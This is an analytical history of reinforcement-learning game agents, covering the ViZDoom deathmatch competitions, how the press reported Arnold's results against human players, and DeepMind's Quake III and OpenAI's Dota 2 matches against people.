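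Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared direct future prediction with a deep Q-network and A3C, giving each 50 million steps of training. All three did well in a simple medikit-collecting task. In a maze full of attacking monsters, the deep Q-network averaged 1.2 kills per round, A3C 5.6 and direct future prediction 33.5. In a more complicated maze, the averages were 0.4, 6.7 and 16.5. Dosovitskiy and Koltun invented direct future prediction and ran all the tests themselves, so they may have tuned the other two methods less well. Still, the deep Q-network's scores suggest that more training alone would not have been enough for Hafner's agent.

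The advantage came largely from the richer feedback. In a version of the first maze with varied wall textures, the full method, which predicted health, ammunition and kills at six future times, averaged 22.6 kills. An agent that predicted only kills at the same six times averaged 10.3, and one that predicted kills only at the most distant time averaged 5.0. Learning to predict health and ammunition therefore made the agent better at killing, even though the test counted only kills.

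Dosovitskiy and Koltun also trained agents on goals whose weights changed at random from round to round and could be negative. They gave one of these agents the goal of preserving its health and ammunition and avoiding kills. It finished with an average of 84 health points and no kills. An agent trained only on the standard goal also killed nothing when given the new goal, but it usually died. On the standard goal, the agent trained on varied goals averaged 28.9 kills, compared with 33.6 for the agent trained only on that goal.

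IntelAct acted on the current frame alone, with no memory of earlier ones. It also needed varied training to play well with unfamiliar textures. An agent trained in the plain maze averaged 33.6 kills there but only 3.9 when the walls had new textures. One trained with 90 sets of textures averaged 22.6 on ten new sets. For the competition's unknown maps, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained a larger network on varied textures in the more complicated maze.

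### What the agents learned and what people supplied

All three agents learned most of their moment-to-moment play, but each also relied on choices made by its designers:

| Agent | Learned | Supplied for training | Written by hand for play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold | exploring, recognising enemies, aiming and firing | enemy labels, shaped rewards, a separate map for navigation practice | the rule for switching networks, constant crouching |
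| F1 | moving, turning, aiming and firing | shaped rewards, exact positions, the order of maps and opponents | faster movement, rules for getting unstuck |
| IntelAct | predicting the results of each action | the three measurements, their weights, the prediction times, varied textures | weapon choice |

Another entrant, Clyde, gives some idea of how much this help was worth, because Ratcliffe, Devlin and colleagues (*Clyde*, 2017) deliberately avoided tailoring it to Doom. They used A3C with a recurrent layer and trained the agent for about 27 hours with five simple rewards: 10 points for a kill, −10 for a suicide, and 1 each for collecting health, armour and ammunition. Clyde learned to fire as often as possible. When its makers penalised shooting, it stopped firing altogether, as Lample and Chaplot's early agent had done.

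In the competition on the known map, however, Clyde scored 393 frags, close to Arnold's 413 and well behind F1's 559. Arnold's labels and second network gave it little or no advantage in frags there over the much simpler Clyde, although Arnold died less than half as often. Clyde's result also qualifies Wu and Tian's finding that A3C learned nothing useful on that map without a curriculum, since it evidently could with other rewards, actions and network layers. F1's large lead is consistent with a benefit from the curriculum, but F1 also had extra rules and a different network, so the competition results don't show which of these caused the lead.

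The agents' builders and the competition's organisers disagreed about whether the agents had learned to dodge. Wu and Tian wrote that moving sideways while shooting helped F1 avoid attacks, and Chaplot and Lample listed dodging rockets among Arnold's learned skills. Wydmuch and colleagues, the organisers, saw no agent try to dodge missiles. None of them reported a measurement that would show who was right.

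### Arnold against twenty people

Lample and Chaplot claimed that Arnold "substantially outperforms" both the game's built-in bots and average humans. They based the comparison with humans on the average scores of twenty players. They did not say how they recruited the players, how much experience the players had with shooters or how long the players had practised. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Carnegie Mellon students for helping to test the system, so some or all of the players may have been students.

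The games took place on the limited-deathmatch map, where the rocket launcher was the only weapon. In one test, each person and Arnold played separate three-minute games against ten built-in bots. In the other, a person and Arnold fought each other for five minutes. These were the averages per game:

| Player | Items collected | Kills | Deaths | Suicides | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
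| Person against bots | 5.2 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 1.52 |
| Arnold against bots | 9.2 | 27.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.12 |
| Person against Arnold | 6.1 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 0.49 |
| Arnold against person | 10.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

(The second ratio should be 5.52 if the averages of 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths are correct.)

Arnold did better than these players, making more than twice as many kills against the bots and dying less often. Its lead was smaller in direct combat, where it killed the person 8.0 times per game and the person killed it 5.5 times. The kill-to-death ratios, 1.33 for Arnold and 0.49 for people, make the contest look more one-sided because they count suicides as deaths, and people killed themselves 3.2 times per game.

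More than 40 per cent of the human players' deaths against the bots were suicides. Lample and Chaplot took this high rate as a sign that people find it hard to aim accurately in a short reaction time. Inexperience is at least as plausible an explanation. A player who fires a rocket at a nearby wall can die in the blast, and people new to the weapon or the map would often make this mistake.

Arnold also had the advantage of days of training on this map against the same kind of bots. Lample and Chaplot did not report human scores on unfamiliar maps or say whether Arnold crouched in these games. The organisers of the 2016 competition judged that no agent came close to human competence, and F1, which had beaten Arnold on the known map, led a human player for only about thirty seconds in a recorded game. Both findings are compatible with Arnold's results if the twenty players were mostly beginners.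 The scores are evidence that Arnold could beat a group of people of unknown skill on a small map it had trained on, but they don't reliably show how it compared with experienced Doom players.

Lample and Chaplot's claim referred to "average humans" in their abstract but to "humans" in their introduction, and Chaplot repeated the broader version in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*. He made a more modest claim to priority in the thesis than before, calling the system only "one of the first" to learn navigation from pixels to actions by deep reinforcement learning. He also wrote that such learning can work well in small, game-like environments but has serious shortcomings in larger and more realistic ones. His later navigation systems built explicit maps.

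## What the Doom competitions of 2016 and 2017 showed, and how they were reported

Arnold, F1 and IntelAct competed in the first Visual Doom AI Competition, which ViZDoom's makers ran at an academic games conference in 2016. They held a second one in 2017. The bots fought one another, and no people took part. The organisers announced the first results on 22 September 2016, and within two weeks a newspaper reported that a computer had beaten humans at Doom.

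### Rules and hardware

Each match was a ten-minute deathmatch, and a bot's score was its frags, the number of opponents it killed minus its suicides. Teams could train their bots however they liked. During matches, the bots received only the picture and the figures a player sees, such as health and ammunition. According to the official rules, Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2016 @ CIG*, a bot that requested the distances to objects would get random noise. The game ran in real time, and each bot had its own computer with an Intel i7 processor and a GTX 960, an ordinary gaming graphics card. A bot that died returned at once, as far as possible from its opponents, and was invulnerable for two seconds.

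The competition had two tracks, each with two hours of play. In the first, the teams knew the map in advance and every bot carried a rocket launcher. The spaces were narrow, so a rocket that hit a wall could kill a nearby opponent or the bot that had fired it. Nine bots entered, but ViZDoom allowed only eight in a match, so a different one sat out each of the first nine matches, and the two weakest sat out the last three.

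The second track used three maps that the teams had never seen. Seven bots started with pistols and had to find better weapons. Wydmuch and colleagues, the organisers, considered this track much harder. On the known map a bot could do fairly well by moving at random and aiming accurately, but on an unfamiliar map it had to decide where to go and which weapon to use. First prize was €2,000, twice the first prize for the known map.

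### How the scoring rule picked the winners of 2016

These were the top three in each track (deaths include suicides):

| Track | Bot | Kills | Suicides | Frags | Deaths | Frags per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known map | F1 | 597 | 38 | 559 | 413 | 1.35 |
| Known map | Arnold | 532 | 119 | 413 | 217 | 1.90 |
| Known map | Clyde | 476 | 83 | 393 | 509 | 0.77 |
| Unknown maps | IntelAct | 297 | 41 | 256 | 83 | 3.08 |
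| Unknown maps | Arnold | 167 | 3 | 164 | 5 | 32.8 |
| Unknown maps | TUHO | 73 | 22 | 51 | 77 | 0.66 |

F1 and IntelAct won because the rules counted frags. Arnold would have won both tracks if the rules had counted frags per death. KitGuru's *'Arnold' is the true king of Doom bots* made much the same argument, citing Arnold's kill-to-death ratio.

Each measure has a bias. Being killed by others does not lower a bot's frag count, so a reckless bot loses little by dying. The ratio favours caution, and Lample and Chaplot, who built Arnold, acknowledged that a bot can improve its ratio by waiting in one place. The ratio is also unstable when deaths are few. One more death would have cut Arnold's ratio from 32.8 to 27.3.

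A compromise is to subtract a penalty c for every death. Arnold then overtakes F1 when

413 − 217c > 559 − 413c, or c > 0.74

and overtakes IntelAct when

164 − 5c > 256 − 83c, or c > 1.18

If each death had subtracted one frag from a bot's score, Arnold would have beaten F1 by 196 to 146 but still lost to IntelAct by 159 to 173. The teams would presumably have trained their bots differently under that rule, so these scores don't predict the result of such a contest. Still, which Doom bot was the best of 2016 depends on how much a death counts against the score.

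Under the actual rules, the two winners were clearly ahead. Engadget's *Facebook and Intel reign supreme in 'Doom' AI deathmatch* reported that each won ten of its track's twelve matches. But most of IntelAct's lead came from the third map, where it scored 130 frags to Arnold's 53. Wydmuch and colleagues wrote that IntelAct clearly surpassed its competitors on all three maps, but by their own figures Arnold won the second by 36 to 32, because IntelAct killed itself 17 times there.

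On the known map, Arnold took second place only 20 frags ahead of Clyde, and the organisers doubted that the order would hold in a repeat. Although its training was unfinished, Clyde had beaten Arnold in five matches. Its programmer, Dino Ratcliffe, told Engadget that his computer's power supply had blown up a day before the deadline, when Clyde had learned from 30 million of a planned 80 million frames. A bot called Ivomi finished last with a score of −578, having killed opponents 149 times and itself 727 times.

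### The crouching trick

Arnold died only five times in two hours on the unknown maps, in large part because it always crouched. Its rivals could not aim downwards and had probably never met a crouching player in training. Wojciech Jaśkowski, the main organiser, said in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *CMU computer beats humans in 'Doom' video game* (2016) that Arnold had narrowly beaten Clyde on the known map "because of a simple trick".

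Devendra Singh Chaplot described Arnold's crouching differently in Inverse's *Inside the One Bot A.I. Rebellion From Hell*, saying, "It turns out our agent learned to duck". Inverse agreed, reporting that Arnold had discovered crouching, worked out that it was an advantage and so learned something the other bots had not. It also asked why such intelligence should be called artificial. In fact, Arnold's programmers had written the crouch into the software, where it amounted to holding down one key. Wydmuch and colleagues later said they might have considered crouching an achievement if a bot had worked out for itself how to use it, but none had.

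Nobody watching a video could have told the two apart, since a learned crouch and a programmed one look the same on screen.

The organisers disabled crouching in 2017. Arnold4, that year's version of Arnold for unknown maps, died 220 times in 100 minutes. The new maps were also smaller and the opponents better, so the loss of crouching does not account for all of the difference from 2016.

### The 2017 competition

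The other changes were meant to raise the standard. A dead bot now had to wait ten seconds before returning, which made survival worth more. Every team had to show in an elimination round that its bot was competent enough for the final. For the second track, the organisers drew five maps at random from highly rated collections made by Doom players. They also re-entered the 2016 winners as a baseline for the new bots.

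| Track | Bot | Place | Kills | Suicides | Frags | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known map | Marvin | 1 | 315 | 67 | 248 | 213 |
| Known map | Arnold2 | 2 | 314 | 69 | 245 | 291 |
| Known map | F1 | 5 | 179 | 15 | 164 | 290 |
| Unknown maps | Arnold4 | 1 | 275 | 0 | 275 | 220 |
| Unknown maps | YanShi | 2 | 275 | 2 | 273 | 186 |
| Unknown maps | IntelAct | 3 | 241 | 20 | 221 | 247 |

Marvin, by Ben Bell, first learned from recordings of people playing and then trained by reinforcement learning against the game's built-in bots. A hand-written routine took over aiming when the network's confidence was low. Only 23.5 per cent of Marvin's attacks did any damage, compared with 32.8 per cent for Arnold2, and its opponents hit it more often than any other bot. It still died least often, because it picked up 272 pieces of armour where Arnold2 picked up 35.

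On the unknown maps, Arnold4 and YanShi killed the same number of opponents, and YanShi lost the title because it killed itself twice. YanShi also died less often, so ranking by frags per death would again have produced a different winner. Margins of two or three frags in 100 minutes are far too small to establish which bot was better. The defeat of the previous champions is firmer evidence, and suggests that the field had improved in a year. F1, for example, scored two-thirds of Marvin's total. However, much of the improvement came from human recordings and hand-written aids as well as better learning.

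The organisers also measured what share of each bot's attacks came when an opponent was in view. They wrote that this figure is usually close to 100 per cent for people. On the unknown maps, it was 76 per cent for YanShi and 55 per cent for Arnold4, the winner. Certain wall textures made some bots fire wildly at the wall, which is dangerous with a rocket launcher. On the known map, 454 of the 2,516 deaths were suicides. The bots also seemed to have little or no memory. Two of them would often meet and walk past each other without either turning to give chase.

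### Could the bots beat people?

The organisers' 2017 call for entries, Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2017 @ CIG*, stated that the previous year's bots had not reached human level in either track. After the second competition, Wydmuch and colleagues reported that one of them could consistently beat every bot by a considerable margin, although it took "some effort and focus". They gave no scores or number of games, so this is an expert's testimony, not a measurement.

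Carnegie Mellon University, however, had already announced that Arnold outplayed both the built-in bots and human players. Its press release, *Computer Out-Plays Humans in "Doom"* (Spice, 2016), called Arnold "the ultimate survivor".

Both statements had some basis because they rested on different tests. Lample and Chaplot had compared Arnold with twenty people of unknown skill, in short games on a small map where it had trained. The organisers had in mind a capable player who knew the game. They also judged the bots on unfamiliar maps, and on defence, escape and exploration as well as shooting. They thought people could easily exploit the bots' weaknesses. A newcomer is unlikely to find those weaknesses in five minutes, but someone who has watched hours of matches can plan how to exploit them.

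The organisers' verdict is the better guide to how well the bots played Doom in general. Arnold beat the people it played against, but the press release's headline should have included the word "some" or "average". In the same release, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at the university, said it was impressive that the bot could "compete with average human beings". Spice introduced him as not involved in the project, but the Post-Gazette identified him as Chaplot's adviser, which readers would have wanted to know when judging his praise.

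### What the press made of it

Accurate reports were available from the start. Engadget explained the two tracks, the scores and the training methods, and presented the event as a contest between programs. The body of Quartz's *Facebook and Intel built killer AIs that dominated a "Doom" video game competition* (2016) was also mostly accurate. Neither outlet reported that a bot had beaten people.

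That claim spread through coverage of Arnold. The sentence that reporters quoted from the paper's abstract said that Arnold outperformed "humans", with no "average" before the word. The website engineering.com reprinted the press release almost word for word as *A.I. Uses Deep Learning to Beat Humans at DOOM*. Others went further than the release:

- PCGamesN's *This deep-learning AI is better at Doom than you are* extended the result to every reader.
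- Inverse called Arnold "much, much better than a human player".
- Kotaku Australia's *Doom Bot Learns To Play Better Than Humans* had it playing "better than any human possibly can", a claim that no experiment had tested.
- ScienceAlert told its readers that the competition itself had pitted AI against human players, which was false.

The same articles got much right. Kotaku Australia and KitGuru reported that Arnold had come second and had the best kill-to-death ratio. Most of the articles explained that the bot played from the screen alone, unlike ordinary game bots. The press release stated that Arnold had used data from inside the game during training, and PCGamesN joked that the students had "cheated a little". The release also repeated the disputed claim that Arnold had learned to dodge shots.

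The earlier work that reporters mentioned was almost all DeepMind's. The press release, the Post-Gazette, Inverse and Popular Science all named the Atari games and Go as the achievements that preceded Doom. This was a fair account of the method's origins, because Arnold's networks derived from the deep Q-network. But it made Doom look like the first shooter that a program had learned to play, and ScienceAlert repeated Lample and Chaplot's claim that theirs was the first architecture for such games. None of these articles mentioned the earlier shooter bots, although Lample and Chaplot's paper cited work from 2008 and 2011 on reinforcement learning in shooters. Neither the paper nor the press mentioned Parker and Bryant's Quake II agents, which had played from a coarse version of the screen.

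A second group of stories was about fear. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning researchers train AI killing machines with 'Doom'* (2016) appeared the day after the results. HotHardware's *Programmers Create Killer AI That Hunts And Exterminates Humans In Doom* added that Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, approved. These stories were partly jokes, but Salon (2016) seemed serious. Salon argued that the bot "can easily be ported" to the real world because it was designed to navigate as humans do, and that "its appetite for death would only increase" there.

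Arnold could not have done this. Its network turned small images of Doom into key presses for the game, and some of the later bots got lost when the wall textures changed. A trained bot's appetite for kills also doesn't grow, because the reward for kills adjusts the network's numbers during training and those numbers stay fixed afterwards. ScienceAlert, which quoted Salon at length, conceded that there was probably no realistic prospect of porting Arnold. Popular Science suggested saving the panic for an AI that could finish the puzzle game Myst.

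Chaplot replied, "We didn't train anything to kill humans", and said that the techniques might one day help self-driving cars and robots. If so, they could presumably help an armed robot too, so it was reasonable to ask what the method might be used for. Salon obscured that question by presenting this particular bot as the danger. Dom Galeon came closer to it in Futurism's *An AI Was Taught to Hunt and Kill Humans In Video Games*, despite the headline. In a passage that ScienceAlert quoted, he granted that the bot had acted only in a world of pixels, but thought it raised questions about how AI was being developed outside games. Both the frightened stories and the admiring ones started from the premise that the machine had already proved itself better than people.

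### Finishing a level

Wydmuch and colleagues considered a deathmatch easier than Doom's original single-player levels, where a player has to find keys and switches to reach the exit. In 2018 they replaced the known-map track with a race through randomly generated levels. A bot had five minutes per level, and if it died, it went back to the start while the clock kept running.

Most bots could not get out of the first room. The winning team, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, had written a fixed routine for opening the door from directly in front of it, but the organisers' recording program counted as a second player and shifted the bot's starting position slightly to one side. The bot finished three of the ten levels. Because the track was supposed to test navigation, the organisers removed the door and front wall of the starting room on six maps and ran the final again (Wydmuch 2018,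 *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1*).

AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* gives the revised results, in which the winner finished seven of the ten levels, the next two bots finished five each, and the fourth finished three. No bot finished the second, eighth or ninth level, and the organisers had classed all ten as easy.

The deathmatch bots, meanwhile, kept improving. According to AIcrowd's results for the 2018 multiplayer track, Bell's new bot Marv2in scored 342 frags on ten new maps, while Arnold4 scored 128 and the 2016 champion, IntelAct, scored 95. In *CIG 2018 Competition Results*, Wydmuch (2018) wrote that the single-player track "seems tougher for now".

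The delay before any reward helps explain why. A bot that acts every four frames makes about 2,600 decisions in five minutes. If it earns a reward only at the exit, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then at the first decision that reward is worth 0.99²⁶⁰⁰, or about five trillionths, of its full value. The designer therefore has to add intermediate rewards, and it is hard to know in advance which steps through an unknown maze should earn one.

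### Doom as a benchmark since 2018

Later researchers mostly returned to fighting and short exercises. *Sample Factory* (2020) presented software that trained agents on billions of steps of play within hours, whereas Clyde had trained on 30 million frames. For duels and deathmatches, the software trained eight agents at once on one 36-core computer with four graphics cards. The agents did better when they chose an action every two frames instead of the usual four, because they could aim and move more precisely. In the single-player versions of these tests, the agents fought the scripted bots that come with Doom.

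Arnold's design was still in use in 2025, longer than its competition results would suggest. *Do We Need Transformers to Play FPS Video Games?* (2025) credited its pair of networks with "optimal results" in deathmatches, although Arnold never won in 2016 and its successor lost heavily to Marv2in. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Gunner*, rebuilt the design with a deeper, 15-layer image network and a different exploration method, but kept the enemy labels and shaped rewards. In 15-minute games with rocket launchers, their agent averaged 312 frags, compared with 254 for a recurrent Q-network like Arnold's. It also killed itself 33 times per game, which was 28 per cent of its deaths.

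Sun and Zhang's comparison leaves the size of the advance unclear. It did not include human players or the competition winners of 2017 and 2018. In a second comparison, a version of Gunner without the new exploration method averaged 202, while the full agent averaged 170 and an older method 166. The deeper network probably helped, but the full agent may not be the best version.

Researchers also use Doom to test narrower ideas. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) used ViZDoom to study agents aided by labels for the objects in each picture. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) trained a very small model on two hours of one person's play in a single circular arena.

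The latest work tests whether an agent can play Doom without practising it. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took general models that accept images and text, trained them on recordings of people playing many games, and then used reinforcement learning in sixteen games built for the purpose. They tested the models on ten ViZDoom maps that had played no part in the reinforcement learning. The larger model's overall score, which combines the rewards of the different tasks, was 0.72, and the best rival's was 0.39. Arnold and F1 did not have this kind of generality. It was weakest in the tasks most typical of Doom, which combined moving and fighting. In those, the larger model scored 0.60 and the same rival 1.19, while the smaller model's score fell from 0.53 to 0.30 during reinforcement learning.

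Trained agents can therefore explore a modest unfamiliar map, collect supplies and beat Doom's built-in bots by a wide margin. How they would now fare against a good human player is unknown, because neither Sun and Zhang nor Ouyang and colleagues tested this.

None of these projects trained an agent to finish one of the original levels either. In *Can Curiosity Driven Agents Play Doom?*, a hobbyist, pythonlearner1025, attempted the first level, "The Hangar", by rewarding an agent for reaching situations it could not yet predict. One version ended up doing nothing, and in another the curiosity reward soon fell to zero. One amateur's failure is weak evidence that the task is out of reach. AutoDoom's hand-written rules can already get through ordinary levels, but AutoDoom works from inside the game's code, while an agent that learns from the screen has to find the exit for itself.

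## Quake III, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: wins against people and the dispute over fair conditions

The makers of the Doom bots never published a full test against skilled players. Between 2017 and 2019, two much richer organisations tested agents against strong players of other games. DeepMind chose the shooter Quake III Arena and the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI, a research group co-founded by Elon Musk, chose Dota 2, a five-against-five battle game with professional tournaments worth millions of dollars. The agents won many matches, some against champions, but critics questioned whether the conditions had been fair.

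### How the Quake III agents learned

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents that played capture the flag in teams of two. A player scores by touching the flag at the enemy base and carrying it home, if his own team's flag is still there. Tagging (hitting) an opponent sends him back to his base and makes him drop any flag he is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

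Each agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel colour image fifteen times a second, whereas earlier learning bots for Quake III had received data about their surroundings instead of images. Each game used a randomly generated map, either a flat maze with a red base and a blue base or a hilly landscape with rocks and cacti, so memorising one map helped little.

A game consists of 4,500 decisions but has only one result. An agent that played against copies of itself and was rewarded only for that result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore trained thirty agents together, as both teammates and opponents. The program chose players of similar strength for each game, so that the outcome was uncertain and the agents could learn from it. Each agent also encountered other styles of play.

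Each agent had its own rewards as well. The designers listed thirteen events, such as capturing the flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture, and gave each agent a table w of what each event was worth:

reward = w(event)

They fixed only which events were good and which were bad. Training then ran at two levels:

1. In its games, an agent adjusted its policy to maximise the discounted total of its own rewards, using an actor-critic method.
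2. From time to time, the program estimated how likely one agent's team was to beat another's. An agent that compared badly received a copy of the better agent's network and reward table, with occasional random changes of 20 per cent to the numbers.

Suppose one agent receives a reward of 1.0 for a tag and a copy of it receives 1.2. If the copy wins more games, its reward values spread through the population. During training, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Wu and Tian had chosen such numbers by hand for the Doom bot F1.

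The network's memory worked at two speeds. A fast recurrent layer updated at every decision, and a slow one updated only once every 5 to 20 decisions, or roughly once a second at the slowest. The slow layer predicted the internal summary of the game that the fast layer would form next, and the fast layer corrected this prediction as new pictures arrived. In simplified form, training maximised

expected reward − D(fast, slow)

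where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fast layer's summary departs from the slow layer's prediction. This penalty favours behaviour that stays consistent for a second or so. A separate store held older memories, and on unfamiliar indoor maps the agent mostly retrieved those it had formed at the entrances to the two bases.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers had pairs of agents fetch flags without opponents. Agents trained by self-play on Quake's standard points collected 9 flags per match. Training in a population raised this to 14, learned rewards to 23 and the two-speed memory to 37. The game's scripted bots, which have access to the whole map, collected 14.

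### Forty players and two professional testers

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in the human tournament. They played two practice games against scripted bots, then seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. They could not talk to one another. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reported that none knew which players were machines. On average, two agents captured 16 more flags per game than two people. No pair of people beat a pair of agents, but a person and an agent together did about 5 per cent of the time.

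This was a better test than Arnold's games against twenty people of unknown skill, because the players had relevant experience and neither side had seen the maps. But the "strong" players were just the best fifth of the forty, and they had nine games in which to learn, while each agent had trained on about 450,000, or a little over four years of continuous play.

Two professional games testers had more time, and they could talk to each other. After six hours on one complicated map that the agents had never seen, the testers were winning consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they coordinated their captures to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers found no such plan, and even after twelve hours of practice they won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent. The agents had general skill, but their habits were predictable and did not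 change when an opponent exploited them.

The agents were also faster and more accurate at close range. They tried to tag an opponent an average of 258 milliseconds after he came into view, compared with 559 for people, and succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 48 per cent for people. People did better at long range, possibly because they had a sharper picture. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level without retraining them, the agents still won about 90 per cent of games, although only against scripted bots.

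The team then ran a more convincing test for *Capture the Flag*, the version published in *Science* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). They trained new agents that received every picture 267 milliseconds late. Strong players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents, intermediate players 12 per cent and the testers 30 per cent. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but handled the flags better. Speed had helped the original agents but was not the main reason they won.

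The game was a reduced version of Quake III in which every player carried the same gadget and the generated maps lacked the usual items to collect. DeepMind later trained agents on tournament maps with the full set of items, but said only that they were "starting to challenge" its own researchers. The results are evidence of human-level play in one mode of Quake III, but the 2018 paper's title refers to "first-person multiplayer games" in general, and its abstract ends by mentioning progress towards "human-level intelligence".

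### Dota 2, one against one

In a normal game of Dota 2, each of ten players controls a hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base.

OpenAI's first bot played a much smaller version of Dota 2, with one hero on each side. On 11 August 2017 it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot "beats the world's top professionals" and had learned from scratch by playing against itself. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Inverse that this was a step towards systems that could learn important real-world tasks, "like being a surgeon".

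Musk made the boldest claim, calling the game "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go" in a tweet reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers*. Figures that OpenAI (2018) later calculated seem to support him, but they describe the full game, not the one-on-one version Dendi lost. In the full game, a hero has about 1,000 valid actions at any moment, compared with an average of 35 in chess and 250 in Go, and OpenAI's system makes about 20,000 decisions per game. These figures measure how many possibilities exist, not how hard it is to beat a person. OpenAI acknowledged that most single actions in Dota matter little, while almost every move in chess or Go matters. The one-on-one bot also reacted in 67 milliseconds, which would not have helped it in Go.

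Reporters noticed at least part of this immediately. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) called Musk "a bit hyperbolic", and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* said that several conditions had favoured the bot. Fortune (2017) repeated the claim about complexity but noted that the match used a reduced version of the game. Coverage of Arnold a year earlier had been much less careful.

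Five days after the match, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller account of how the team had prepared the bot. The team had approved a few dozen sets of items for the bot to buy and had trained one opening manoeuvre separately. On the Monday of the tournament, the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early, so the team added that purchase to the bot's training. On Wednesday, a new version kept losing health in the opening phase. The team used Monday's bot for that phase and the new one for the rest, and finished combining the two twenty minutes before the next professional arrived. SumaiL, a leading one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to Thursday's version and called it unbeatable, but he beat Wednesday's version 2–1.

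OpenAI also let visitors play more than 1,000 games and try to beat the bot by any means. Three tactics worked:

- A player could get the bot's creeps to chase him around the map, again and again, until the bot's tower fell.
- Two early purchases made a player much faster than the bot, which allowed a quick first kill.
- A very skilful player could kill the bot at the start by landing several spells in quick succession.

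Creep-chasing is the most revealing of these tactics, because a program that has only played against itself may never have faced it. *Leveling the Playing Field*, by Canaan, Salge, Togelius and Nealen, describes a warning that the AI researcher Mike Cook gave in 2018 about OpenAI's later team of bots. Cook named the same tactic and added that skill in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, could make the bots seem better overall than they were.

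The next day, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan called the result awesome in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (Irpan, 2017), but said only "maybe" to whether it was a step forward for machine learning. According to OpenAI, dozens of professionals practised against the bot, and the commentator William "Blitz" Lee said that it had changed how people played one-on-one games. TD-Gammon had a similar effect on backgammon openings, but the claim about Dota 2 rests on one commentator's opinion rather than thousands of simulated games.

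### OpenAI Five

For the full game, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one network each controlled a hero. The network received about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface, including the position and health of every visible unit, rather than a picture. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing pictures for every training game would have multiplied the computing needed many times over.

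The learning method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), an existing actor-critic method that keeps each change to the policy small. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and 20 per cent against older versions. It earned rewards for winning and for things such as gold and kills, minus whatever the other team earned. To teach teamwork, the designers mixed each hero's reward with the team's:

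hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. When τ, the weight given to that average, is 0, the hero keeps the whole point. At 0.5 it receives 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and at 1 all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0 towards 1 during training, so heroes first learned to increase their own rewards.

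The discount factor also rose to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions per second, a reward about five minutes away then counts half as much as an immediate one. With the value of 0.99 that many Doom and Atari agents used, a reward nine seconds away would count half as much.

In early 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, trained only through self-play, beat other bots but struggled against people. It stopped struggling once the team randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training. OpenAI Five used the same technique.

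These were the main public matches:

| Date | Opponents | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | Dendi | won 2–0 | one against one |
| 5 August 2018 | a team including four current or former professionals | won 2–1 | restricted choice of heroes; audience chose the bots' heroes in the third game |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | lost both | a third party chose the heroes |
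| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | won 2–0 | 17 heroes |
| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 public teams | won 7,215, lost 42 | 17 heroes |

In June 2018 OpenAI Five still played without wards, which let a team watch distant areas, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams fight over, though both are central to the professional game. By the matches at The International that August, the limited choice of heroes was the only major restriction left. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) pointed out that the changing rules made it hard to compare the month's results. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) added that the later opponents were much better, and that the bots had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reported that both human teams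 amused themselves by trapping bots in situations the bots had not learned to escape.

Eight months later OpenAI Five beat OG. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training. By then the system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, and the final version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version that had lost in August. That comparison somewhat favoured the final version, since the older one had trained on an earlier edition of the game. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions* noted that the match did not use the format in which professionals normally choose their heroes.

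The four days of public games were a better test of whether people could find weaknesses. OpenAI's 99.4 per cent win rate counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, presumably often because it was losing. Without those, the system won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent. Most of the opponents were ordinary players. Only 29 teams won any games, but *Leveling the Playing Field* records that one of them won ten in a row, so at least one group had apparently found a method that worked.

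### AlphaStar and the two sets of conditions

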